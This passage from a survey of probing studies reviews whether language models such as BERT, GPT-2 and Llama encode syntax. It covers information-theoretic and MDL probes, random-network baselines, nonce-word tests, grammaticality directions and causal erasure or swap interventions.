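H(T) is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the vector, measured in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't calculate H(T | R) exactly, but a probe's average loss, measured as −log₂ of the probability it gives to the correct label, is an upper limit on it. A weak probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty and so underestimates the information in the vectors, H(T) − H(T | R). Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the strongest probe available, however large it is. They also asked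 why memorising should count against a probe, since learning a language involves memorising words.

The next step of the argument undermines the search for syntax altogether. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence S by a fixed procedure. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't add information about anything else, so the vectors can't contain more information about the syntax than the sentence does. They don't contain less either, provided that no two sentences produce the same vectors, because it would then be possible in principle to work back from the vectors to the sentence. Therefore

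I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

This proof doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights, as long as different sentences get different vectors. Asking whether BERT's vectors contain syntactic information is therefore uninformative, because the answer is yes for almost any network. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT might make the information easier to extract, and recommended that later work find a way to measure this.

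Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments support the same conclusion. They compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, in 11 languages. In one task, the probe had to name the grammatical relation between two linked words. For English, the uncertainty about the relation was 4.48 bits initially, 1.00 bit with fastText and 0.45 bits with BERT. They describe the difference between the two models as 12% of the initial uncertainty, the largest gain in any of the languages, and conclude that BERT adds little to a simple baseline. That seems too pessimistic, because BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText had left.

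For parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the 11 languages. In theory, BERT can't do worse in any of them, since its vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues' explanation is that the information was there, but the probe had too little training data to learn to extract it.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction with the same mathematics. A probe's average loss breaks down into

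loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL is the gap between the probe's probabilities and the best possible ones given the vectors. H(T) is the same for every probe, so a low loss can come from informative vectors or from a probe that has learned the task well.

Zhu and Rudzicz derived nearly identical errors for control tasks and for the baseline comparison that Pimentel and colleagues used. In practice, though, the two criteria's rankings of more than 10,000 probe settings correlated at only 0.09 to 0.16 in three languages. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because switching from accuracy to loss within a single criterion gave similar correlations. But with correlations this low, a probe that does well on one criterion may easily do badly on the other.

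### Measuring ease in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how easily labels can be extracted from vectors by counting the bits needed to communicate the labels. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.01. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed for him to get one.

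In the simpler of two versions, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger batches. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next label)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum covers every later label, using the latest probe's probabilities. If the vectors make the pattern easy to find, the probe predicts well after a few examples and most of the labels are cheap to send. Random labels stay expensive because the probe has to learn them word by word. The second version charges for the probe's weights directly, and it gave similar results.

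Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's input vectors, it scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones. By accuracy alone, the random tags seemed to match the vectors better, but they took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real tags. On the first layer, the random tags took 515 kilobits and the real ones 96. Across ten probe designs tested on the input vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was always shorter for the real tags.

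Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that the code gets longer as the dataset grows, so its length depends on the dataset as well as the vectors. They revised the earlier argument to measure how much a learner can extract from the vectors after a given number of examples. Under this definition, processing can add information, because a language model may put a sentence into a form that is easier to learn from.

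The information can also be negative. With very few examples of English dependency relations, vectors from BERT and similar models led to worse predictions than ignoring the vectors, because the probe overfitted. FastText vectors didn't have this problem. In the part-of-speech experiments, random word vectors needed far more examples to approach the same level as fastText vectors. Both kinds of vector identify the word, so in principle they contain the same information, and the difference in the number of examples reflects how easily the probe can extract it.

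### What an untrained network already provides

A short code shows that a property is easy to extract, but not that the model's training made it so. To test whether training mattered, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's input vectors, replaced all the weights above them with random ones, and again trained a probe to predict the relation between two linked words.

| Vectors | Accuracy (%) | Code length (kilobits) |
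|---|---|---|
| ELMo input vectors | 80.9 | 175 |
| Random layer | 90.3 | 106 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 94.0 | 74 |

The random layer accounts for about two-thirds of the reduction from 175 to 74 kilobits, and training accounts for the rest. The random layer mixes information from nearby words into each vector, and those words often help identify a grammatical relation.

The result also depends on which weights the researchers randomise. Voita and Titov's random ELMo kept its trained input vectors, so it still contained much of what ELMo had learned about individual words, and it scored 95.7% on parts of speech. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset every weight in GPT-2, and the accuracy of a linear part-of-speech probe fell from 89.6% to 38.8%. The two experiments used different models and probes, but the trained input vectors probably explain much of the gap between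 the random baselines. Researchers can use a baseline with random upper layers to test what a model learned about combining words, but they need a fully random one to test everything it learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It argues that researchers should test their findings against a randomised network of the same design, because beating chance is too easy. In its demonstration, a probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative scored above chance on a fully randomised BERT. It also suggests randomising one block of the network at a time or using partly trained copies, since researchers can use each comparison to answer a different question about where a result comes from.

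In an extreme case from chemistry, *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network that designs molecules. Probes scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the gaps for the other properties were similarly small. Only the trained network could design useful molecules, so training had achieved something that these probes couldn't detect. The structural probe does much better on this test, since it recovered far more links from BERT than from a random recurrent layer.

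### Using the language model as its own probe

Li and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not using a separate probe. They gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by a word from it, and had the model predict a special symbol for that word's part of speech as the next token. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the input to steer the model towards the task. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, on both a trained and an untrained GPT-2.

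| Method | Trained: real tags (%) | Trained: random labels (%) | Untrained: real tags (%) | Untrained: random labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Non-linear probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The two standard checks lead to opposite conclusions about how much prompting learns by itself. On the untrained model, prompting is barely more accurate than always giving the most common tag, which scores 12.6%, so it seems to learn almost nothing by itself. But on the trained model, it learns more of the random labels than either probe, which gives it the lowest selectivity of the three. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on random labels depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The table supports this, since all three methods scored lower on random labels when the model was untrained.

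GPT-2 can't have learned the random labels before the prompting experiment, so the model and its prefix must have learned them during it, and they could have learned real parts of speech in the same way. The untrained baseline can't rule this out, because resetting the weights removes both what the model had learned about grammar and whatever makes a trained model quick to learn new tasks.

### Predicting the vectors from the grammar

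Even a probe that memorises nothing may succeed by using a related property. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe might predict it from information about the word's identity. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts a model's vectors from a list of known features. They then remove one group of features, fit the regression again, and see how much worse it does:

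unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total variation in the vectors

For BERT, the syntactic features included each word's part of speech, its grammatical relation and its depth in the tree. The lexical features were fastText vectors. Removing the syntactic features increased the unexplained variance even when the fastText vectors remained, so the lexical features can't account for the whole effect. Removing the fastText vectors increased it more. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in two speech models, with smaller effects.

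The method also shows that a property can be decodable and still account for very little of the variation in a model's vectors. In the top layers of a speech model trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe could recover speech sounds, but removing the phonetic features barely affected the encoding probe's predictions of the vectors. The model may still use speech sounds, because the encoding probe measures how much the vectors vary with a feature, and a small variation could have a large effect on the output.

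Some of the contribution that Shen and colleagues attribute to syntax may come from word order. They counted a word's position and the sentence's length as syntactic features, and BERT receives each word's position as part of its input. Removing only the grammatical features from the regression, while keeping position and length, would show how much of the contribution comes from word order.

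## Whether tree probes detect abstract syntax or surface cues

Word order and word meaning are among the cues that could raise a tree probe's score even if the vectors contained no abstract syntax. In "The child by the window ate a sandwich", a probe could link "ate" to "sandwich" because people eat sandwiches, and "a" to "sandwich" because the two words are neighbours. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one doesn't rule out these cues, since training also teaches a model which words go together. If the vectors contain abstract syntax, a probe should still recover the tree when researchers remove the cues.

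### Nonsense words

Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but makes no sense. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, went further and used invented words, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky". They took one-syllable nonwords that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility and added English endings by hand-written rules, which gave 1,361 words. In the test sentences of an English web treebank, they replaced real words with invented ones of the same class and form, such as a plural noun with an invented plural noun. Articles, prepositions and other words without a matching nonword stayed in place, and the trees didn't change.

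Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT). They scored the first, the structural probe, by how well its predicted distances correlated with those in the tree. The second, the perceptron probe, also predicts distances but is trained directly to get the minimum spanning tree right. They scored it by the percentage of links it recovered.

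On the nonsense sentences, the share of links the perceptron probe recovered was 15.4 percentage points lower on average. The probe still beat all the baselines, and with BERT it was 20.4 points ahead of a probe that had only fastText vectors and word positions.

The structural probe started with a smaller lead. Its strongest baseline ignored the words and gave every sentence of a given length the same tree, built from the most common links in training sentences of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. Part of the problem is that undirected trees are easy to guess. Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible undirected trees, compared with more than a billion once the links have directions and labels.

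Maudslay and Cotterell concluded that the probes use meaning, but they did not conclude that the models lack syntax. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may come to rely on meaning even if the vectors also contain purely syntactic information. Training a probe on nonsense sentences would help to settle whether the vectors contain it, but Maudslay and Cotterell didn't have enough nonwords. Some of the drop in performance on nonsense sentences could also come from unfamiliarity, because the models have never seen the nonwords and may receive them as several unrelated pieces.

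*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how well models perform on such sentences, rather than what a probe recovers. It compared grammars based on hierarchical structure with grammars whose rules depend on linear word order. Models did better on the hierarchical grammars. This advantage shrank with nonsense words but didn't disappear.

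### Real words in nonsensical sentences

Researchers can avoid unfamiliar words by shuffling familiar ones between sentences. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) did this in five languages in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*. They replaced each noun, verb, adjective and adverb with another that appears elsewhere in the treebank with the same word class, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. For example, they replaced a verb that had a subject and an object only with another verb that had appeared with both. Further rules corrected errors such as "an" before a consonant.

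The probe produces directed, labelled trees from two linear maps, one for distances and one for link types. It was trained on ordinary sentences, using representations from multilingual BERT and from mGPT, a multilingual next-word model. The table shows the percentage of words for which the probe found the correct head.

| Language | BERT, original | BERT, nonsensical | mGPT, original | mGPT, nonsensical |
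|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 55.8 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| English | 74.2 | 70.4 | 58.9 | 53.4 |
| French | 76.0 | 71.6 | 69.6 | 63.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 81.0 | 84.2 | 77.4 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

The probes kept most of their score. When a word also had to have the correct label, they stayed at least 15.9 points above baselines that used input vectors or randomised models. Scores for mGPT fell further than those for BERT in every language. Because mGPT predicts the next word, it has no access to a head that comes later in the sentence, so it may depend more on meaning to guess the structure.

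Some of the drop may also come from ungrammatical sentences. In small samples, one or two annotators per language judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, 73% of the German and 87% of the French. The probe did worse when Arps and colleagues matched replacements only by word class, which makes ungrammatical sentences more likely.

BERT's probe scores fall much less on the shuffled sentences than on sentences with nonwords, though the two studies used different probes and scores, so the figures aren't directly comparable. One likely reason is that real words still carry information about their grammatical use. A model that has learned that "devour" takes an object can use this even when the object is implausible, as in "devour Tuesday". This knowledge is about individual words, but it is still grammatical. Shuffling makes the word combinations implausible, and the probe evidently relies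 little on plausibility.

### Distance, depth and nearby nouns

Neither test changes word order. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* examines word order as a cue, using 80,000 sentences generated from templates. The researchers trained the structural probe and the polar probe on ordinary web text, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They checked whether the probes recovered the link between a subject and its verb.

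Putting adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", tested the effect of distance alone. The link is the same as in "The mouse moves", and no other noun could be the verb's subject. A distance of three words still lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's.

Chains of clauses such as "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves" test the effect of depth, because the distance between subject and verb stays constant while the clauses get deeper. Probe accuracy fell with depth, then partly recovered in the last clause. Sentences with clauses nested in the middle help separate depth from distance, because the deepest subject and verb are also the closest together, like "fox protects" in "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves". The probes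 did better on the inner pairs than on the outer ones, so distance mattered more than depth.

Nearby nouns caused errors even in simple sentences. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link "moves" to both "mouse" and "cat", and most of the resulting trees were wrong. The sentence has the same form as "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", where "are" should ideally be closer to "keys" than to "cabinet". The trained probes often failed to place the words this way, although they did somewhat better with BERT's vectors.

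These errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. If only one of them matches the verb, the verb's ending helps identify the subject, so the probe seems to benefit from agreement. Verbs with the wrong ending also led to more errors. People make more mistakes with such verbs too, but they have no trouble finding the subject of a sentence this short.

When the researchers trained a classifier to predict which links in ordinary text the polar probe would find, distance and depth were the most useful features. A word's predictability had a weaker and less consistent effect. The researchers measured it by surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word in its context. They expect the probes to cope better with nonsense than with long or deep links. The results from the shuffled treebanks support this, but those with nonwords are less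 encouraging. Unlike an invented word, a surprising word in ordinary text has a meaning and a grammar that the model has learned.

The probes still recovered links far more accurately than word order or the distances between untouched vectors did. The exceptions were very deep links in ordinary text (depth 10) and the neighbouring pairs in nested clauses, where the untouched vectors did equally well. The probes therefore detect something that the raw distances don't show, but less reliably as sentences get harder.

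### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* offers several explanations for these errors. Most links in the training sentences connect neighbours, so a probe can reduce its error by treating nearby words as linked. A linear map may also distort structure that the model encodes non-linearly, or the model itself may not represent some of the links.

For short sentences, the first two explanations are more plausible, because a model with seven billion parameters can probably still track who is moving after two adverbs. For clauses nested three deep, which people also struggle with, the failure could well be in the model itself.

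Retraining the probe on sentences with more long and deep links would help to separate these explanations. If the same kind of linear map then recovered such links, the vectors must already have contained the information. The test sentences would need new words and structures, because otherwise the probe could just learn where the subject and verb appear in each template.

### One direction for grammaticality

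Researchers can test for general syntactic information without recovering a tree by checking whether a model's vectors distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Sentences can be ungrammatical for many unrelated reasons, so if one direction in the vectors separates the two groups whatever the reason, it must reflect something more general than any single construction.

Such a direction might only record how likely a sentence is, rather than whether it is grammatical. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with "The key to the cabinets are on the table". This sentence is ungrammatical, but it contains a common kind of slip and is probably more likely than many correct sentences about unusual events.

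Wang, Qiu and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, made copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, and trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the copies. They tested the probe on benchmarks that linguists had built around real grammatical contrasts. In six models with one to nine billion parameters, it separated grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences better than the models' own probabilities did. It did worse than the probabilities at separating plausible from implausible sentences, which suggests that it isn't simply measuring how normal a sentence looks.

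The English probe also worked in other languages. With Gemma 2 9B, it scored a random acceptable Swedish sentence above a random unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. The probe's scores correlated only weakly to moderately with log-probabilities (0.09 to 0.47, depending on the model and benchmark). A separate linear regression on the vectors could predict much of the variation in probability, so the vectors contain that information, but the grammaticality probe also measures something else.

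Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They took the vector at the end of each sentence, centred the vectors by subtracting their mean, and calculated

θ = average grammatical vector − average ungrammatical vector

The probe classifies a new sentence with vector x as grammatical if θ · x is positive. It fits only these two averages, so it has little capacity to memorise.

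To test whether the direction was general, Li and Kim used 40 sets of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". Each set tests one grammatical contrast. They fitted a direction on each set and tested it on all 40. They counted a combination of fitting set and test set as a success if its accuracy was significantly higher than that of probes with shuffled labels and the difference was at least 5 points.

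The success rate ranged from 8% in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to 94% in Llama 3.1 8B. Leaving out combinations from the same area of grammar lowered the rate by only about 2 percentage points on average, so most of the successes came from transfer between different areas. In a word-by-word version of the test, the signal appeared at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical but not at the word before.

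Li and Kim then tested whether sentence probability or plausibility could explain the direction. They fitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong answer. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. When they fitted the direction on plausible sentences and tested it on implausible ones, accuracy fell by about 1 point on average.

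They also removed other properties from the direction. If φ is the direction that separates, for example, true sentences from false ones, then

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

is what remains of θ at a right angle to φ. Removing directions for plausibility, truth and similar properties made almost no difference. But removing the average of the directions from other grammatical contrasts left the probe guessing at chance. This is the best evidence that the different contrasts share a direction, since each one depended on what it had in common with the rest.

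The shared direction is far from a complete test of grammar. In the five models with the strongest results, average accuracy on English was 66.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Directions fitted on English worked almost as well on other languages in the Llama models, but much less well in OLMo 7B and Qwen3 4B.

A general direction for grammaticality also doesn't imply that the model represents trees. The model could have separate checks for agreement, word order and other rules that all feed into one signal that something is wrong. Li and Kim acknowledge that they haven't yet established a link between their direction and sentence structure, and they plan to repeat the tests with nonsense words.

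### Clause types that the annotation may not mark

Another way to look for abstraction is to see whether a tree probe reflects distinctions it wasn't trained on. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* compares three types of question:

- Bare: "What did she see him eat?", where the second verb has neither "to" nor a tense
- Infinitival: "What did she expect him to eat?", where "to" comes before the second verb
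- Finite: "What did she think he ate?", where the second verb is in the past tense

The researchers intended the pronoun ("him" or "he") to be one link from the second verb ("eat" or "ate") in all three types of question (bare, finite and infinitival). If a probe trained only on tree distances gives different distances across the types, the difference should come from something the trees don't mark. In all 13 models, at most layers, the two words were closer together in finite questions and farther apart in infinitival questions than they were in bare ones. The distance typically changed by 0.1 to 0.3, from a baseline of about 2 to 3.

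Distance in the sentence can't explain the finite result, because the pronoun is right next to the verb in both the bare and the finite questions. The researchers turn to minimalist syntax, Chomsky's theory that the grammar builds sentences in stages called phases. In their analysis, a finite clause encloses the pronoun and verb in a shared phase, whereas an infinitival clause puts a phase boundary between them without enclosing both. Phase theory doesn't cover vectors, so they also assume that words in the same completed phase end up closer together in vector space.

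The main verbs also differ between the questions, so the researchers ran a control with "expect" in both the finite and infinitival versions. The pronoun and verb were again farther apart in the infinitival version in all 13 models. But the finite distance was no longer consistently smaller than the bare one, and in four models it was typically larger. The remaining result, a greater distance in infinitival questions, could come from the extra word "to".

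To address this problem, the researchers replaced the main verb's vector with one from a different type of question, leaving the words unchanged. They then measured the distance between the pronoun and the second verb and the distance between "what" and the pronoun, expecting the two to change in opposite directions. Both distances changed as predicted in 8 of the 13 models, so the word "to" can't be the whole explanation. The experiment measured only changes to other vectors, so it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on them.

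A more serious doubt is whether the pronoun and verb are equally far apart in the trees for all three questions. The researchers checked this with an automatic parser, which gave a constant distance in 98.8% of cases. But the probe learned its distances from a treebank annotated under Universal Dependencies, and that scheme's guidelines suggest that the distance varies. In "We expect them to change their minds", the guideline page on *xcomp* makes "them" the object of "expect". "Change" also depends on "expect", so "them" and "change" are two links apart. In a finite clause, the subject is only one link from its verb.

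If the treebank follows this rule, training taught the probe to put "him" and "eat" farther apart than "he" and "ate". The same may be true of the bare questions. Universal Dependencies' *Specific constructions*, a guideline for an earlier version of the scheme, makes "you" the object of "let" in "let you get a pet". GUCorpling's annotation guide for another English treebank treats "let" and "allow", both used in the phase study, the same way. The annotation would then give finite clauses the shortest distance, "to" could push the infinitival distance above the bare one, and the two effects together would produce the whole pattern without phases.

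The distances between "what" and the pronoun fit this explanation less well. Under the guidelines, "what" is two links from "he" in the finite question and three from "him" in the infinitival one, yet in all 13 models the probe put "what" and the pronoun farthest apart in finite questions.

This may be because all 13 models process text from left to right. "What" therefore has the same vector in every question, and the pronoun's vector can't reflect the verb that follows it. After "What did she think", "he" must start a new clause, whereas "him" after "expect" can attach directly to the main verb. The probe may put "he" farther from "what" simply because "he" is deeper in the tree. Annotating the questions by hand under the treebank's own rules would show whether the pronoun and verb are the same distance apart. Retraining the probe without infinitival and bare clauses would show whether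 it still separates the three types.

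## Whether models use the syntax that probes find

A model's vectors can contain a sentence's syntax even if the model ignores it when predicting words. If models do use what tree probes find, we could reasonably expect models whose trees are easier to recover to make fewer grammatical mistakes. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 32 models with up to eight billion parameters and found almost no relationship between the two.

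### Probe scores and grammatical accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues measured grammatical accuracy with BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs such as "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" and the same sentence with "aggravates". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 areas of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

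They trained three syntax probes on newspaper text: the structural probe, a variant that only rotates and rescales the vectors, and a probe that picks out each word's head. They then applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences and fitted a line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a model that scored 10 points higher on the probe would be about 1.3 points more accurate on BLiMP. This slope could easily be due to chance (p = 0.117), and the probe score explained only about 5% of the variation between models (adjusted R² = 0.049). The slope for the head probe was zero. For subject–verb agreement, where syntax should matter most, all three slopes were slightly negative.

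A model with better vectors might do well on both tests for reasons unrelated to syntax. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues trained a fourth probe to predict how far apart two words' vectors are in GloVe, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. They compared only words with the same part of speech, so this probe had little syntax to find.

Of the 13 areas of grammar, the only one in which a syntax probe significantly predicted accuracy was the agreement of words like "themselves" with the noun they refer to. But the non-syntactic probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, so this one result isn't persuasive.

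These results are a good reason not to rank models by their probe scores, but they don't show that any of the 32 models fails to use the syntax that probes find in it. The models could all depend on syntax and differ in accuracy because of their training data or vocabulary. An attachment score also averages over every link in a sentence, while a minimal pair may depend on just one. Finally, the estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 32 models. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the slope of roughly −0.04 to 0.30, which includes zero and twice the estimated slope.

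Agarwal and colleagues also made a comparison within each model, which bears more directly on whether the model uses the syntax that the probe finds. In four difficult sets of pairs, they identified the link that should decide the answer, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". They counted a match if the probe found the link and the model got the pair right, or if both failed. In three of the four sets, the match rate was only 40–60% for most models.

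To interpret this range, it helps to know what unrelated errors would produce. If the probe finds the link in a share a of the sentences and the model gets a share b of the pairs right, the expected match rate is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

The formula gives 50% when b is 0.5, however good the probe is, and 82% when a and b are both 0.9. Matches were generally rarer in the harder sets, as the formula predicts, so the probe's errors and the model's errors look largely unrelated.

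Even so, the probe may be at fault. The agreement sets contain a second noun near the verb, and such nouns cause errors in tree probes even in very short sentences. The model could be tracking the right subject in a form that the probe doesn't detect. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart without altering vectors, which Agarwal and colleagues didn't do.

### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced a way to test whether a model needs a property by erasing it. They applied the method to BERT's final layer:

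1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on, so that only the part of each vector at right angles to them remains.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a linear probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and count how often it still predicts the right word.

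Removing any direction from a vector may lower the model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In a further check, they gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing labels could explain the loss.

One of the properties was the dependency label, the name of the relation between a word and its head, such as "subject" or "object". Erasing it lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%, but removing random directions also lowered accuracy, to 12.3%, so the drop is not strong evidence that BERT uses syntax. The procedure had removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, which left little information of any kind.

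The results for broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, are more convincing. Here the procedure removed 264 directions, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% when random directions were removed. The starting accuracy was high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%.

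The result for phrase boundaries was the opposite. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would be right 59.3% of the time. Yet erasing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy when the words were visible, and reduced it by about one point when they were hidden. The output layer therefore makes little use of phrase boundaries, even though they are easy to decode. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use them in earlier layers.

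In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment with two gentler ways of erasing. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average vector of words without that label to the average vector of words with it. For dependency labels, it removes 41 directions instead of more than 700. LEACE is similar, but is mathematically guaranteed to remove everything a linear probe could use. The table shows BERT's accuracy with the words visible, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

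| Property erased | Method | Accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | Original | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Dependency labels | Mean projection | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Dependency labels | LEACE | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Detailed parts of speech | Original | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Detailed parts of speech | Mean projection | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Detailed parts of speech | LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 |
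| Broad parts of speech | Original | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Broad parts of speech | Mean projection | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| Broad parts of speech | LEACE | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Erasing dependency labels with the gentler methods lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, down from 87. These figures are better evidence because removing random directions with the same methods does almost no harm. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original method, removing random directions did more harm than erasing the labels.

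Two problems remain. Dependency labels overlap with parts of speech (an article is nearly always a determiner of a noun), so erasing the labels also erases much of the information about a word's part of speech. Random directions are also a lenient comparison, because directions that separate groups of words probably account for more of the variation in the vectors than random ones do. A stricter comparison would remove directions that account for just as much variation but have nothing to do with grammar.

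The losses were also concentrated in a few kinds of words. Erasing broad parts of speech with either gentle method lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 88% to 21%, but left accuracy on verbs unchanged. The experiment supports the fairly narrow conclusion that BERT's output layer uses grammatical categories, particularly to predict function words.

None of this tests whether models use whole syntax trees. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Tucker and others that altered models' vectors based on the syntax that probes had found in them. The models' outputs sometimes changed as predicted, but the effects weren't consistent across models or probes.

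### Swapping a property for its opposite

Erasure can leave a model with vectors unlike any it would normally compute. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing one value of a property with another, for example singular with plural. This also lets them predict how the output should change, and in which sentences.

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) sets out predictions for how BERT should behave if it uses clause boundaries to find a verb's subject. In "The boy that the teachers like is happy", the verb "is" comes after the relative clause and agrees with "boy". Suppose a researcher hides "is" and alters the vector at that position so that the verb seems to be inside the relative clause. BERT should then be more likely to choose "are", to agree with "teachers". The same change should have no effect if both nouns are plural,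 or if the sentence has no relative clause. Changing the vector in random directions provides a further control.

Much of the recent work uses a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the direction to swap from the model's output instead of from grammatical labels. It needs two sentences that differ in the property. If b is a vector from the base sentence, s is the matching vector from the source sentence, and a is a direction of length 1, the altered vector is

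b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

This replaces b's component along a with the source sentence's and leaves the rest of b unchanged. For example, if b = (2, 1), s = (−1, 5) and a = (1, 0), then b′ = (−1, 1). Training adjusts only a, with the goal of making the model continue the base sentence as it would have continued the source.

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied this to sentences in which a word appears away from its usual place. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the filler, and the missing object after "liked" is the gap. That sentence can end after "liked", whereas "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". After the swap, the model should expect the second sentence to end at "liked" too.

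Success on the training construction proves little, because the direction was trained to have this effect. Boguraev and colleagues therefore trained directions on six constructions and tested them on a seventh, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". They used Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters.

The directions changed predictions in held-out constructions significantly more than in two sets of control sentences. One set tested subject–verb agreement. The other used verbs that take an object, such as "liked", and verbs that don't, such as "ran", so it had the same possible continuations as the held-out constructions but no filler. The directions therefore do more than make a full stop more likely.

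The shared representation isn't fully abstract, though. Transfer was weaker when one sentence had a person as its filler ("who") and the other a thing ("what"), which linguists don't expect to affect the structure. Transfer also didn't seem to extend across clause boundaries, even though English fillers can be several clauses away from their gaps. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) also reports that directions learned from common constructions, such as questions, transferred well to rare ones, such as "The boy, the man liked", but less well the other way around. The models seem to have learned something general about fillers and gaps that still depends on the words and constructions involved.

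### Steering agreement across languages

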